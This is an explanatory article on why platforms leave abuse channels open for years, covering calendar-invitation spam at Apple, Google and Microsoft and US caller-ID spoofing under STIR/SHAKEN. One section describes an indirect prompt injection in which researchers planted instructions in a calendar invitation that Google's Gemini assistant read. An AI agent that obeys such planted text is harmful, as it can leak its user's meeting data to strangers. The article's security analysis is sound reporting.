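# Why large platforms leave known abuse channels open for years, and what that predicts for AI agent exploits

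## What is a known abuse channel, and when does it count as closed?

In March 2026, scammers added fake receipts to some people's calendars without their agreement. The receipts used Malwarebytes's name, listed a charge of several hundred dollars for several years of security software, and gave a phone number to call if the charge looked wrong. There was no charge, and callers reached a scammer who might ask for card details or remote access to their computer (Malwarebytes, 2026).

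An abuse channel is a feature or protocol that works as designed but that outsiders use to deceive, spam or defraud people. For example, unless the user has changed a setting, Google Calendar adds an invitation to the calendar as soon as it arrives, whoever sent it, so a scammer doesn't have to break into anything. Techlicious found that default still in place when it reported on a scam warning that Google issued in June 2026. The telephone network and text messaging also have abuse channels, because a caller can show somebody else's number and the sender of a text can often choose the name that appears above it. Both are examples of spoofing, which means falsifying the identity that the recipient sees. An abuse channel becomes known when the company that runs the service hears of it from a researcher, a customer or a newspaper. Companies have left some known channels open for many years.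 The reasons are also relevant to AI agents that read strangers' messages and act for their users, because such agents have an abuse channel of their own.

### Flaws and abuse channels

An abuse channel is a feature that works as its makers intended but also serves people who misuse it. For example, a calendar app adds events from strangers because its makers wanted invitations to appear without fuss, and it treats a scammer's false receipt the same way as a client's meeting proposal. A flaw, by contrast, is a gap between what a program does and what its makers meant it to do. If a stranger could read someone's appointments by sending an event with an overlong title, engineers could find the faulty lines and correct them, and no honest user would miss the old behaviour.

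Sources disagree on whether the open calendar is a vulnerability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a definition quoted in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), counts flaws, user errors and features, meaning intended functions that attackers can misuse. *What is a vulnerability?* (2017), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), also includes weaknesses that result from "an intended feature condition". The open calendar qualifies under either definition. Security firms that deal with the spam itself have tended to the opposite view. During a wave of calendar spam in 2019, Tenable wrote in *No, You Aren’t Being Invited to Win a New Car*: "This isn’t a vulnerability; it’s a function of your calendar working as intended." In 2026 the security company Check Point, quoted in Zorz's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026), described a much larger wave in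 nearly the same terms.

In Tom's Hardware's *A Spammer Added a Fake Event to My Google Calendar*, an editor describes a phone alert for a meeting that turned out to be an advertisement. Google had filtered the invitation email into his spam folder but still added the event to his calendar. He called this a "gaping security hole", but admitted that the same default had many times reminded him of required meetings whose emails he had missed. He was right on both points, so a company that wants to close the hole has to decide what to do about the benefit.

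Whether a channel is labelled a vulnerability matters because much of the security industry works from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which numbers each vulnerability so that everyone can track it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A calendar whose policy is to accept invitations from everyone doesn't violate that policy by accepting one from a scammer. The rules advise the organisations that assign numbers to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially where the behaviour would surprise users, but allow them to leave out defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Perversely, the case for leaving a channel out of the catalogue gets stronger the longer it has been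 notorious and the more help pages explain how to switch it off.

The product's supplier usually also gets the first say, because the program offers each case first to the assigner whose remit fits best. If the supplier declines to number a problem that is already public, a body higher in the program must make its own judgment. The rules also allow a behavior to be reclassified as a weakness when the code hasn't changed. Their example is protocols that send data unencrypted, which were once ordinary but now count as a weakness because of "changes in attitudes". An abuse channel could in principle be reclassified the same way.

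Google distinguishes abuse risks from security vulnerabilities. Its *What is an abuse risk?* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way, and gives the example of an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. The obvious remedy is a quota, but someone has to decide how many lookups are too many, and an honest person with a very long contact list may hit the limit. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability "requires a fix", whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", which need protection against exploitation at scale but often should not be disabled.

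*Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (Brown and Henson, 2018) formally invited researchers to report more abuse techniques that were "not strictly security vulnerabilities". Google had already been paying for some such reports for two years. When Google later raised the rewards, Threatpost's first example of this kind of abuse was unsolicited calendar invitations. Google counts an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can grow to many victims or has consequences for privacy, and it rules out single instances, naming spam as a common example. It also warns that abuse reports may take longer to assess, because reviewers have to study the motives and incentives of would-be attackers. The program will therefore reject a user's report of one fake receipt, even though it gives Google accurate information about the channel.

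A real case can involve both an abuse channel and a flaw. Black Hills Information Security's *Google Calendar Event Injection with MailSniper* describes how the firm's testers could create an event on a target's calendar without sending any email, and could bypass the account settings that were supposed to prevent it. The open calendar is an abuse channel, and the failure of those settings is a flaw that made the channel harder to avoid.

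### The parties

The platform is the company that runs the service and chooses its default settings. On the phone network, several companies share this role, because the caller and the person called may be customers of different firms and neither firm controls the whole route. Senders use the service to reach other people, and most of them are honest, such as a recruiter, a dentist's office or a new client. The recipient gets the event, call or text and suffers most of the direct harm when it is false. An attacker is a sender whom the service has no way to distinguish from the honest ones. The regulator, where there is one, is a public body with the power to order the platform to act, fine it or make it pay for losses.

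Only the platform can change the default for everyone. Recipients can protect themselves individually if they know how, but honest senders have reason to hope they don't, because genuine invitations from strangers come through the same channel as scams.

### When the clock starts and stops

Comparing a calendar with a telephone network requires a single measure of delay. The delay runs from the first public report of the abuse or the first report to the company, whichever came earlier, until the abuse no longer works against ordinary users on default settings. The channel counts as closed only at that point. If a protection is optional, covers only some users, or can be bypassed by attackers, the channel is partly closed and the delay continues.

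The point at which a channel counts as closed matters a lot. Suppose a photo service lets strangers add pictures to anyone's album, and scammers start filling albums with fake prize notices.

| Date | What happens | State of the channel | Time since first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | A researcher writes to the company | Open | 0 |
| June 2016 | A newspaper describes the scam | Open | 1 year 3 months |
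| February 2018 | The company adds an option to refuse strangers' pictures, which users must switch on | Partly closed | 2 years 11 months |
| October 2021 | New accounts start with the option on | Partly closed | 6 years 7 months |
| May 2023 | The company switches the option on for existing accounts | Closed | 8 years 2 months |

The company could truthfully say that it gave users an optional remedy 20 months after the problem became public. The default did not change for everyone until 98 months after the researcher's letter. Both accounts are accurate, but the company will naturally use the earlier date in a press release.

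Google Calendar has been through the middle stage of this timeline. According to Android Police, Google first let users choose whether to accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after a reply. It kept "everyone" as the default and later began testing "known senders" with a handful of users. Organisations can also change the setting for their own users. Boise State University (2025) did this for all faculty and staff on 28 October of that year, so that an invitation from an unfamiliar sender no longer appears until the recipient vouches for the sender. This closed the channel for the university's faculty and staff, but it remained partly closed for the service as a whole.

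Default settings are a better test of whether a channel is closed than optional protections. A scammer who writes to a million addresses reaches all the recipients who never opened the settings page, and they are likely to be the people who have not heard of the scam. This test is harsh on companies, since an option does protect everyone who uses it.

The date a channel became known is less certain than the date it closed. Reports to companies are often private, so there may be one older than the earliest public report, and any interval measured from that public report is a minimum. The report also has to describe the same abuse on the same service. *Spam Delivered via .ICS Files* (Mertens, 2016) records three calendar files that arrived on 18 October 2016 at addresses Mertens had set up to attract spam. The files came through Yahoo's mail servers and were made to look like Yahoo calendar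 events. This is good evidence that spammers were already trying the format, but it does not establish that a stranger's event would appear in Google Calendar unasked, so it cannot alone set the start date for that service.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, to take actions for a user. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Miggo put such text in the description of a calendar invitation, where Google's Gemini assistant would read it while answering an ordinary question about the user's schedule.

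AI agents also blur the distinction between a flaw and a channel. No maker intends an assistant to obey a stranger, but assistants are meant to read text and act on it. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, argues that vendors can block particular techniques once they are discovered but cannot block the whole class with current models. If so, agents need two measurements. The time to fix runs from the first report to the company until the reported attack stops working. The time to close the channel runs until planted text in general stops working on ordinary users. A developer may fix many reported attacks quickly without ever closing the channel.

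### What long-lived cases can and cannot show

Discussions of slow repair tend to start with calendar invitations, false caller numbers and false text-message senders because these lasted long enough to leave dated complaints, news reports and official rules. That makes them a biased sample of abuse channels. SecurityWeek (2020) reported that Google had identified more than 750 abuse risks in the first two years of its expanded reward program. Few of these can have become public grievances, since some were presumably minor and Google may have dealt with others before anyone outside noticed.

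A list of the channels open on a given day can greatly exaggerate how often a platform leaves channels open for years. If a platform acquires ten new abuse channels every year, closes nine of them after a month and leaves the tenth open for ten years, then after a decade about ten long-lived channels are open on any given day. The short-lived ones, nine a year and each open for a twelfth of a year, add 0.75 on average. More than nine in ten of the open channels are therefore long-lived, although the platform closed nine in ten of all its channels within a month.

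The famous cases therefore give no estimate of how long a typical channel stays open. They can show how a channel stays open for many years and, where it was closed, what led to the closure. But even if the harm from every long-lived channel falls on recipients, this explains the delay only if the harm from quickly closed channels did not. That is hard to check because quick closures left the fewest records.

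Researchers commonly report exploits against AI agents to the developer in private and publish once a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. Miggo's attack on Gemini, for example, was already mitigated when the news appeared. A collection of published agent exploits will therefore over-represent fixed ones, while a collection of telephone and calendar abuses over-represents unfixed ones. Comparing the two without allowing for this would make AI developers look faster at fixing exploits than they are.

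## Why can strangers still put events in people's calendars?

Strangers can still put events in people's calendars because the calendar program creates the event before the recipient has decided whether to accept it. Apple, Google and Microsoft have all responded to calendar spam since 2016, but mostly by adding tools that a user or an administrator has to find and use.

### From an email to a reminder

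A calendar invitation normally travels as an email with a small text file attached, whose name usually ends in .ics. The file has labelled fields for details such as the title, start time, place, description and organiser, and the sender writes all of them, including the organiser's name. When the email arrives, the recipient's calendar program reads the file and creates an event from it. The event then appears in the day's schedule and triggers a reminder like any other. Its description can hold a link, a telephone number or instructions for an AI assistant that later reads the calendar.

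The security company Fortra traced these steps in Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, during a 2026 campaign of fake warnings that a company's web domain was about to expire. Outlook put the meeting on the calendar as "tentative" even if the recipient never opened the email. The attackers filled in the organiser field so that the invitation seemed to come from Microsoft, and attached a file that led to a password-stealing page.

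A spam filter often fails to keep the event off the calendar. In *ICS phishing*, Jeon and Murphy describe calendar entries that appeared on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace even though a filter had blocked the email or moved it to the junk folder. Whether this happens depends on the recipient's calendar settings. Jeon and Murphy work for Sublime Security, which sells protection against these attacks. Their colleague Mark Morris, whom Zorz quotes, attributed the problem to email and calendars using different protocols. The filter removes the message, but by then the event is a separate record in another system. On Microsoft 365 the event also keeps the email's attachments, so a PDF with a malicious QR code can stay on the calendar after the email is gone.

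An organiser can add a guest to a Google Calendar event without sending an email. The event still goes straight onto the guest's calendar, and an email filter has nothing to inspect. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, told staff and students at Brown University that scammers' events often arrived this way.

*iCloud Calendar Spam* (2016) quotes Aaron Douglas, who explained that Apple's system took invitations emailed to people's iCloud addresses, turned each one into a notification on the phone or Mac, and deleted the original email. Douglas also found that accepting, declining or choosing "maybe" all sent a reply to the spammer, and that there was no other way to get rid of the invitation. Google Calendar had the same drawback in 2019. The usual way of clearing an unwanted event therefore confirmed to the spammer that the address belonged to a real person.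 Apple users worked around this by creating a new calendar, moving the spam into it and deleting the whole calendar.

Strangers can also add events in two ways that don't use invitations, so a setting that refuses strangers' invitations doesn't prevent either. First, a person can subscribe to a calendar that somebody else publishes, such as a list of public holidays. The device then fetches updates from the publisher's server, and whoever controls that server can add events. BetaNews' *Is your digital calendar putting you at risk?* describes research that found millions of devices syncing daily with servers that attackers were using. Second, 9to5Google noted that on Android phones, an app with permission to use the calendar can add events.

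### Apple's response in 2016

Spam invitations to iCloud calendars rose sharply before Black Friday in November 2016. They advertised dubious discounts on Ray-Ban and Oakley sunglasses and seemed to come mainly from Chinese email addresses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Addresses iCloud Calendar Spam With New 'Report Junk' Option* (2016). On 30 November Apple apologised and said it was "identifying and blocking suspicious senders". AppleInsider's *Apple investigating iCloud Calendar spam solution* noted that Apple did not explain how.

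Less than two weeks later, Apple added a "Report Junk" button to the calendar on iCloud.com, which let users remove an invitation without replying to the spammer. Fortune (2016) noted that the button was not yet available on the iPhone or Mac, where Apple's customers commonly read their calendars. By September 2019, iPhone users could report junk invitations that reached them by email.

The button works only after the invitation has arrived. To keep invitations off the calendar, a user had to change a setting on the iCloud website so that they came as emails instead of notifications. The setting already existed during the 2016 wave, when users recommended it to one another. Apple's *iCloud User Guide* still described the same choice in July 2026, made separately for each of a user's email addresses. Despite Apple's measures, a spammer it had not yet identified could still reach anyone who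 had not changed the setting.

### Google's response from 2019 to 2026

A similar wave reached Google Calendar in 2019. *Google Calendar spam issue will get a fix, but you'll need workaround* (Android Authority, 3 September 2019) reported that Google had acknowledged the problem on its support forum. Google said it was "working diligently to resolve this issue" but gave no date, and it closed the discussion to replies. Two days later, *Calendar Spam Is on the Rise. Here's How to Avoid It* (Alsever, 2019) reported that, according to Google, users could already stop invitations from being added automatically, and the company was working on new ways to identify and block spammers, possibly for release in the coming months.

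The existing setting kept genuine invitations off the calendar, as well as unwanted ones, until the user dealt with them. In December 2021 Google changed it so that users could have either every invitation added or only those they had answered by email (*Prevent unwanted invitations from being added to your calendar*, 2021). The stricter option was off by default.

Google announced a better option on 20 July 2022 in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*. A known sender is someone in the user's organisation or contacts list, or someone the user has dealt with before. Invitations from anyone else arrive only by email and go on the calendar if the user accepts them. This let users keep most spam off their calendars without having to approve every meeting with a colleague. Engadget's *Google Calendar has a new feature meant to weed out spam invites* noted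 that Google had promised a fix three years earlier. But the default still showed everyone's invitations, as Chrome Unboxed reported at the time. The option also does little against a scammer who has taken over a colleague's or client's account, since that account is already a known sender.

In 2023 Google emailed users to promote the known-senders option, a step 9to5Google described as rare. Google evidently wanted more people to use the option, but it asked each person to turn it on. It could have made the option the default and used the same email to explain how to switch back.

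Some organisations, including Boise State, changed the default themselves. Mount Holyoke College made "known senders" its default on 1 December 2025, according to its *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*. Brown announced the same change in March 2026. Grossi attributed it to a worldwide increase in calendar phishing, and warned that people who manage someone else's calendar or often meet outsiders would notice it most. Brown let individuals switch back, and could not have stopped them, because Google then let administrators choose a default but not enforce it.

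According to Google's guide for administrators, *Automatically add events to calendars*, a new default applies to existing calendars as well as new ones, unless the owner has already changed the setting, and it usually takes effect within a day. Google can therefore already move a large group of people to a safer default without overriding anyone's choice, so engineering difficulty probably doesn't explain the delay. The likelier reasons are the benefits of the open default to honest senders and recipients.

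Google made two further changes in August 2026. The first, announced on 14 August, lets administrators decide which of the three options their users may choose. Previously, according to Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap August 10th*, administrators could "only choose the default value". A university can now forbid the open setting, for example. The change doesn't help organisations whose administrators don't use it, or people with personal accounts, who have no administrator.

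The second lets users block a person from within Google Calendar. Google presented it as protection against repeated spam. Blocking removes the selected event and stops new invitations from that person, but leaves their other events on the calendar. It works only from a computer and only against other Google accounts. Google tells users to block anyone without a Google account through Gmail. Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker who's always spamming you* (2026) added that Google was offering the feature to Workspace customers and individual Workspace subscribers, which leaves out ordinary personal accounts. Blocking is more useful against a persistent colleague than against a spammer, who can open another account. The feature came almost seven years after Google first spoke of new ways to block spammers.

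Neither change altered the default. Google's current help page for users, *Manage invitations in Calendar*, lists the three options without marking a default, but Brown University's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* gives the default as "From everyone", and Techlicious found the same in June 2026. The new admin control also starts at "From everyone", according to *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, thenote.app's summary of the 14 August announcement.

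### Microsoft's response in 2025

Microsoft's main change was for security teams. Until September 2025, when a team deleted a malicious invitation email from every employee's inbox, the meeting could stay on their calendars. Microsoft's *Hard delete action now removes calendar entries from malicious meeting invite emails* (2025) announced on 11 September that "Hard Delete", the most thorough way of removing an email, would remove the calendar entry too. The change was on by default.

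This change closed a real but narrow gap. Outlook still creates the calendar entry when the email arrives, so employees can see it until somebody notices the attack. When Fortra tested the milder remedies of moving the email to junk or soft-deleting it, the meeting stayed on the calendar. The change doesn't help people without a security team.

Outlook users have also lost a protection, and are worse off than Google's customers on this point. According to Fortra, an earlier version of Outlook let users turn off the automatic handling of invitations, but they no longer see that setting, and only an administrator can change it. Fortra found that administrators had trouble applying it consistently across mailboxes, and that it did not fully solve the problem. Jeon and Murphy recommend the known-senders setting to Google's customers, but had not verified any equivalent for Microsoft 365 when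 they wrote.

### Phishing through genuine services

Scammers also send invitations through companies that recipients and filters trust. In one of Jeon and Murphy's examples, the attacker set up a conference call with FreeConferenceCall.com, which automatically attached a calendar file to its email. The attacker's text told recipients to ignore the conference number and call a different one. Sublime Security's *Calendar phishing attacks expanding across service providers* describes another invitation, apparently sent through the webinar service Demio, that named PayPal as the payment method and directed questions to an ordinary Outlook address.

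Zorz reports a longer chain from 2026, also found by Sublime. The attacker used a Gmail account to send a Google Calendar invitation with a link to a page on Framer, a website builder. Google automatically rewrites links in invitations so that they pass through google.com, which made this one look safer. Victims who clicked it and ignored their browser's warnings downloaded ScreenConnect, a genuine remote support program that the attacker had set up to control their computers. Every service in the chain was real and free to use, so a filter that judges messages by the sender's reputation has little evidence of an attack, and the attacker can try again at almost no cost.

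### How much calendar spam is there?

Nobody has published a count for the early waves of calendar spam. Fortune wrote in 2016 that it was unknown how widespread Apple's problem was, and the 2019 reports describe a flood of spam but give no figures.

The figures for 2026 come mostly from companies that sell email security. Check Point counted a few thousand malicious calendar emails in April, more than 118,000 in September (about 4,000 a day) and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October (more than 50,000 a day). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Calendar Phishing Targets 40,000 Organizations* (2026) reports that the fake Microsoft 365 invitations reached more than 40,000 organisations.

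Other figures are harder to use. Sublime reported that its August total was 1,216% above July's, and that its total for the first half of September was 1,426% above August's. Together these imply about 200 times as many attacks in half of September as in all of July. *Keep seeing strange meetings and events in your calendar?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a rise of 33,000% since May, or about 330 times. Without the starting number, that could mean a rise from ten to 3,300 or from a thousand to 330,000.

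These figures count attempts, and none shows how many people clicked a link or lost money. Check Point's count covers only emails, so it misses Google Calendar events that arrive without an email. The evidence for a steep increase in 2026 is still strong because separate companies saw it in their own data. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a campaign between April and June that used calendar invitations as one step in delivering malware, though it does not show how common such campaigns were.

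### How long has the channel been open?

For Apple and Google, it is safest to measure the delay from the date the company is known to have acknowledged the problem, though both delays began earlier. For example, 9to5Mac called iCloud calendar spam a "long-running issue" when Apple apologised for it.

| Date | Service | What changed | Time since acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Apple iCloud | Apple apologises and promises to block senders | 0 |
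| 11 December 2016 | Apple iCloud | News of the "Report Junk" button on the website | 11 days |
| 3 September 2019 | Google Calendar | News that Google has promised a fix, with no date | 0 |
| 13 December 2021 | Google Calendar | Option to add only answered invitations, off by default | 2 years 3 months |
| 20 July 2022 | Google Calendar | Option to add only known senders' invitations, off by default | 2 years 10 months |
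| 14 August 2026 | Google Calendar | Administrators can restrict users' options | 6 years 11 months |
| 18 August 2026 | Google Calendar | Workspace users can block a sender | 6 years 11 months |

Google Calendar's abuse channel was still only partly closed in early December 2026, at least seven years and three months after Google acknowledged it. It was already partly closed in 2019, when users could turn off the automatic adding of invitations. Google's later options made protection much more convenient and probably led more people to use it. But an ordinary user who has never opened the settings page is as exposed to a stranger's invitation as in 2019.

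Apple's case is less certain, but the evidence suggests that it has partly closed the channel. Ten years after the apology, users can still choose to receive invitations as calendar notifications, and Apple relies on filters to keep out the bad ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much those filters catch. The large waves reported in 2026 involved Microsoft's and Google's services. Apple's filters may work well, or security companies may just see less of iCloud because their customers are mostly businesses.

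There is no reliable date from which to count how long Microsoft has known about the problem. The company must have known before 11 September 2025, when its notice announced a remedy, and Fortra describes the change as a response to a bug report. Counting from the notice gives a minimum of almost 15 months. Outlook's channel is only partly closed, because the remedy works only if a security team finds the invitation and chooses the right kind of deletion.

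## Why can callers still show a false number?

Caller ID spoofing is older than calendar spam, and governments have done much more to stop it. The message that sets up a call includes the caller's number, which the caller's side can often fill in, just as a scammer fills in the organiser's name on a calendar invitation. Since June 2021, the larger US phone companies have had to vouch for the numbers on their customers' calls. But in late 2025, fewer than half of the calls in one large sample arrived with any such assurance, and companies had given their highest assurance to some numbers that the callers had no right to use.

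### Why the network believes the number

On a simple home line, the phone company knows where the call comes from and supplies the number itself. An office with its own switchboard may have 200 extensions and one public number, so the switchboard sends the phone company the number to show. Internet calling lets anyone with suitable software do the same. The caller's company passes the number to the next company on the route, and each company passes it on until it appears on the recipient's screen. This worked well enough when there were few companies and they could rely on each other. By April 2026, more than 10,800 voice providers had filed in the database where US phone companies must register.

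Callers can often lawfully show a number that doesn't match their line. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but shows the office number, and a business that shows its toll-free number so that customers can call back. Under US law, showing a misleading number is illegal only if the caller does it "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Phone companies can't tell what a caller intends, and a scammer posing as the doctor's office shows the same number as the doctor. They might be able to check whether the caller has a right to use that number.

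### How a company signs a call

STIR/SHAKEN, the US system for vouching for numbers, is built around that right. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes how it works in a set of proposals titled *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). Suppose a dental office calls a patient. The office's phone company creates a block of data containing the office's number, the company's name and a grade, called an attestation. It signs the block with a secret key and attaches it to the internet message that sets up the call, along with the address of a matching public key. The patient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. A successful check tells the patient's company who vouched for the number and that nobody altered the data on the way.

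| Grade | What the signing company asserts | When the dental office's call would get it |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | The company itself assigned the office its number |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number | The office got its number from a different company |
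| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | The call reached the signing company from abroad |

An A grade applies to the number rather than the caller's honesty, so if a scammer rents a number under a company name, the phone company that assigned it can correctly grade the calls A. The grade alone doesn't determine whether the phone rings. The receiving company usually feeds it into software that estimates whether a call is unwanted, then blocks the call, labels it or lets it through. The system covers only voice calls, so it doesn't prevent false sender names on text messages.

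### How a call loses its signature

Suppose the dental office's phone company signs the call with an A and hands it to a long-distance company, which picks the cheapest route. Part of that route runs over circuits that predate internet calling. The signalling on those circuits has a place for the caller's number but none for the signature, so the signature is lost.

When the call returns to an internet-based network, a later company on the route may sign it again. That company has never dealt with the dental office, so it can give only a C. Current rules don't require it to sign at all, because they require the first company after the caller's own to sign an unsigned call, and here that company received the call with its signature intact. The patient's phone company therefore gets either a C or no signature.

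A scammer's call showing the dental office's number could take the same route and look the same on arrival. The patient's phone company can't safely treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud while so many legitimate calls lack one.

Some companies may use the older circuits for this reason. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* raises the suspicion that some companies route calls this way "to launder their identity" from calls they have signed. TransNexus sells signing software, so it has an interest in wider signing, but trade groups for businesses that make many calls have told the FCC much the same thing. The published figures can't settle the question, because a company looking for the cheapest route and a company hiding its part in a scam might choose the same circuits.

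### From spoofing services to compulsory signing

In 2004 a website called Star38 began offering false caller IDs to debt collectors and private investigators. Services such as SpoofCard soon sold them to the general public. Congress responded with the Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law on 22 December 2010 and banned deceptive spoofing.

The ban has been hard to enforce. Many fraudulent callers work from abroad, and those fined by the FCC rarely pay. The FCC can't sue to collect a fine, so it has to refer the case to the Department of Justice. Between January 2018 and November 2023 it referred nine robocall cases, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Research Service counts a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho resident as recovered in 2024, but the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate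 Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, states that neither the FCC nor the attorney general collected anything that year.

The TRACED Act of 30 December 2019 put the burden on phone companies instead, directing the FCC to make them adopt STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for the internet-based parts of their networks. For the older circuits, it accepted either an upgrade or work towards another way of authenticating calls, so a company could comply without authenticating any calls on those circuits.

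The FCC also gave small companies, those with 100,000 or fewer lines, two more years to start signing calls. It later shortened this to one year for small companies without lines of their own, because it thought they were a likely source of illegal robocalls. Orders in 2022 and 2023 extended the signing requirement to companies that bring calls in from abroad and to some that carry calls mid-route.

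By December 2025 only two hardship extensions were left, one for companies that can't obtain signing credentials and one for small satellite providers, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). Neither explains much of the gap in signing. FCC staff found that 338 companies, about 3% of those registered, claimed the credentials extension without a proper explanation, and most of them gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption. Only nine companies claimed the satellite extension. The exemption for older circuits, which has no end date, matters far more.

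The channel is still only partly closed. Congress knew about spoofing by December 2010, so the delay has lasted at least 15 years and 11 months, more than twice as long as Google Calendar's.

### How many calls arrive signed

The share of calls that are signed is much higher for the seven largest US carriers than for the rest. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics to phone companies, found that 86% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2024. For 2025, GSMA's summary, *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, gives 85% for the largest carriers and 17.5% for the smaller ones. In the first half of 2026, TNS found about 85% and about 20%.

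TransNexus instead measures the share of calls that still carry a signature when they reach the phone companies that use its software. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and was 44.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

| Calls counted | Period | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the seven largest carriers | 2024 | 86% |
| Between the seven largest carriers | 2025 | 85% |
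| Between the seven largest carriers | First half of 2026 | About 85% |
| Between smaller carriers | 2025 | 17.5% |
| Between smaller carriers | First half of 2026 | About 20% |
| Arriving at TransNexus's customers | October 2024 | 49% |
| Arriving at TransNexus's customers | September 2025 | 38% |
| Arriving at TransNexus's customers | December 2025 | 44.4% |

None of these is a random sample of American calls, but they are consistent with one another. The largest carriers mostly exchange calls over internet links, where signatures survive. A call that starts or ends with a smaller company is much more likely to cross an older circuit. Scammers can choose which company to start with, so the 85% gives little reassurance. The figures also don't show steady progress, since those for the largest carriers have stayed level for over two years.

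Even a signed call often carries little information. In October 2025, 25.2% of the calls reaching TransNexus's customers were signed with an A, 3.4% with a B and 7.9% with a C. Only an A means that a company has fully vouched for the number, so about three calls in four lacked that assurance.

### When a false number gets an A

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls showed the number of a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of these calls with an A without checking the number shown. It relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers it used.

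The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, $6 million and referred the unpaid fine to the Department of Justice in December 2024. It proposed fining Lingo $2 million and later settled. The signatures helped by identifying the company that had vouched for the calls, but they didn't warn the people who answered.

Phone companies and their suppliers have offered many figures on how common such mistakes are, but some of these figures don't measure mistakes. TransNexus found that in December 2025, 88.1% of the calls signed by the ten most prolific signers of robocalls had an A, but a robocaller who rents its numbers may have been entitled to an A. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A, but some of those grades may also have been correct.

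Better evidence comes from numbers that the caller certainly had no right to use. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. A carrier that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number, so the share of false assurances is smaller than that. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody should be using, so an A on one is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and companies outside the top tier gave an A to 57%.

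The industry also traces suspicious calls back along their routes. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports about 75 traces that found a spoofed number with an A attestation. In about 1,000 more, a company further along the route had given the A or B attestation, although only the company that puts a call on the network may do so. The traces cover a selected sample of suspected illegal calls, so these counts don't give a rate for calls in general.

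Wrong grades have two main causes. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and some have interpreted this loosely. Others profit from the traffic and don't want to look closely. The industry body that controls signing credentials, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), can revoke them. But as of May 2026, it had permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative only when a company failed to pay its fees or supply revenue data. In its report on 2025, STI-GA (2026) described a review that identified 52 companies for possible removal and led to the removal of only a few.

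### Has signing reduced spoofing?

Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID rose from 53,763 in 2020 to 57,075 in 2021, the year signing became compulsory, and then fell to 29,180 in 2024. That drop of nearly half probably isn't just because people gave up complaining, since complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list fell by only a quarter over the same three years. Signing may explain part of the drop.

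Scammers can also call from real numbers instead of spoofing them. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) acknowledged that robocallers were getting round its protections through internet phone companies with access to real numbers, and it tightened the conditions for that access. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders.

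### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC's triennial report to Congress in 2025 had acknowledged the problem of wrong grades. On 20 May 2026 the agency proposed rules to deal with them and with several loopholes in signing:

- Phone companies could not deliberately send a call over a route that drops the signature when they are able to use one that keeps it. The FCC had declined to make this rule in 2020, when signing was new.
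- Companies in the middle or at the end of a route would have to block unsigned internet calls that show North American numbers, apart from emergency calls.
- Every company in the middle of a route would have to sign unsigned calls that arrive over older circuits before passing them on as internet calls.
- Companies that resell another network's service would have to choose the grade for their own customers' calls, because the network's owner often doesn't know who those customers are.
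- A customer's general promise, of the kind Lingo accepted, would no longer justify an A.

Phone companies would also have to investigate the carriers that send them calls and cut off the bad ones. This could work if a few carriers are responsible for most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conferencing company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The proposed base fine is $1,000 for each wrongly graded call. At that rate, Lingo would have faced a fine of nearly $4 million for its 3,978 calls, about twice what the FCC proposed at the time.

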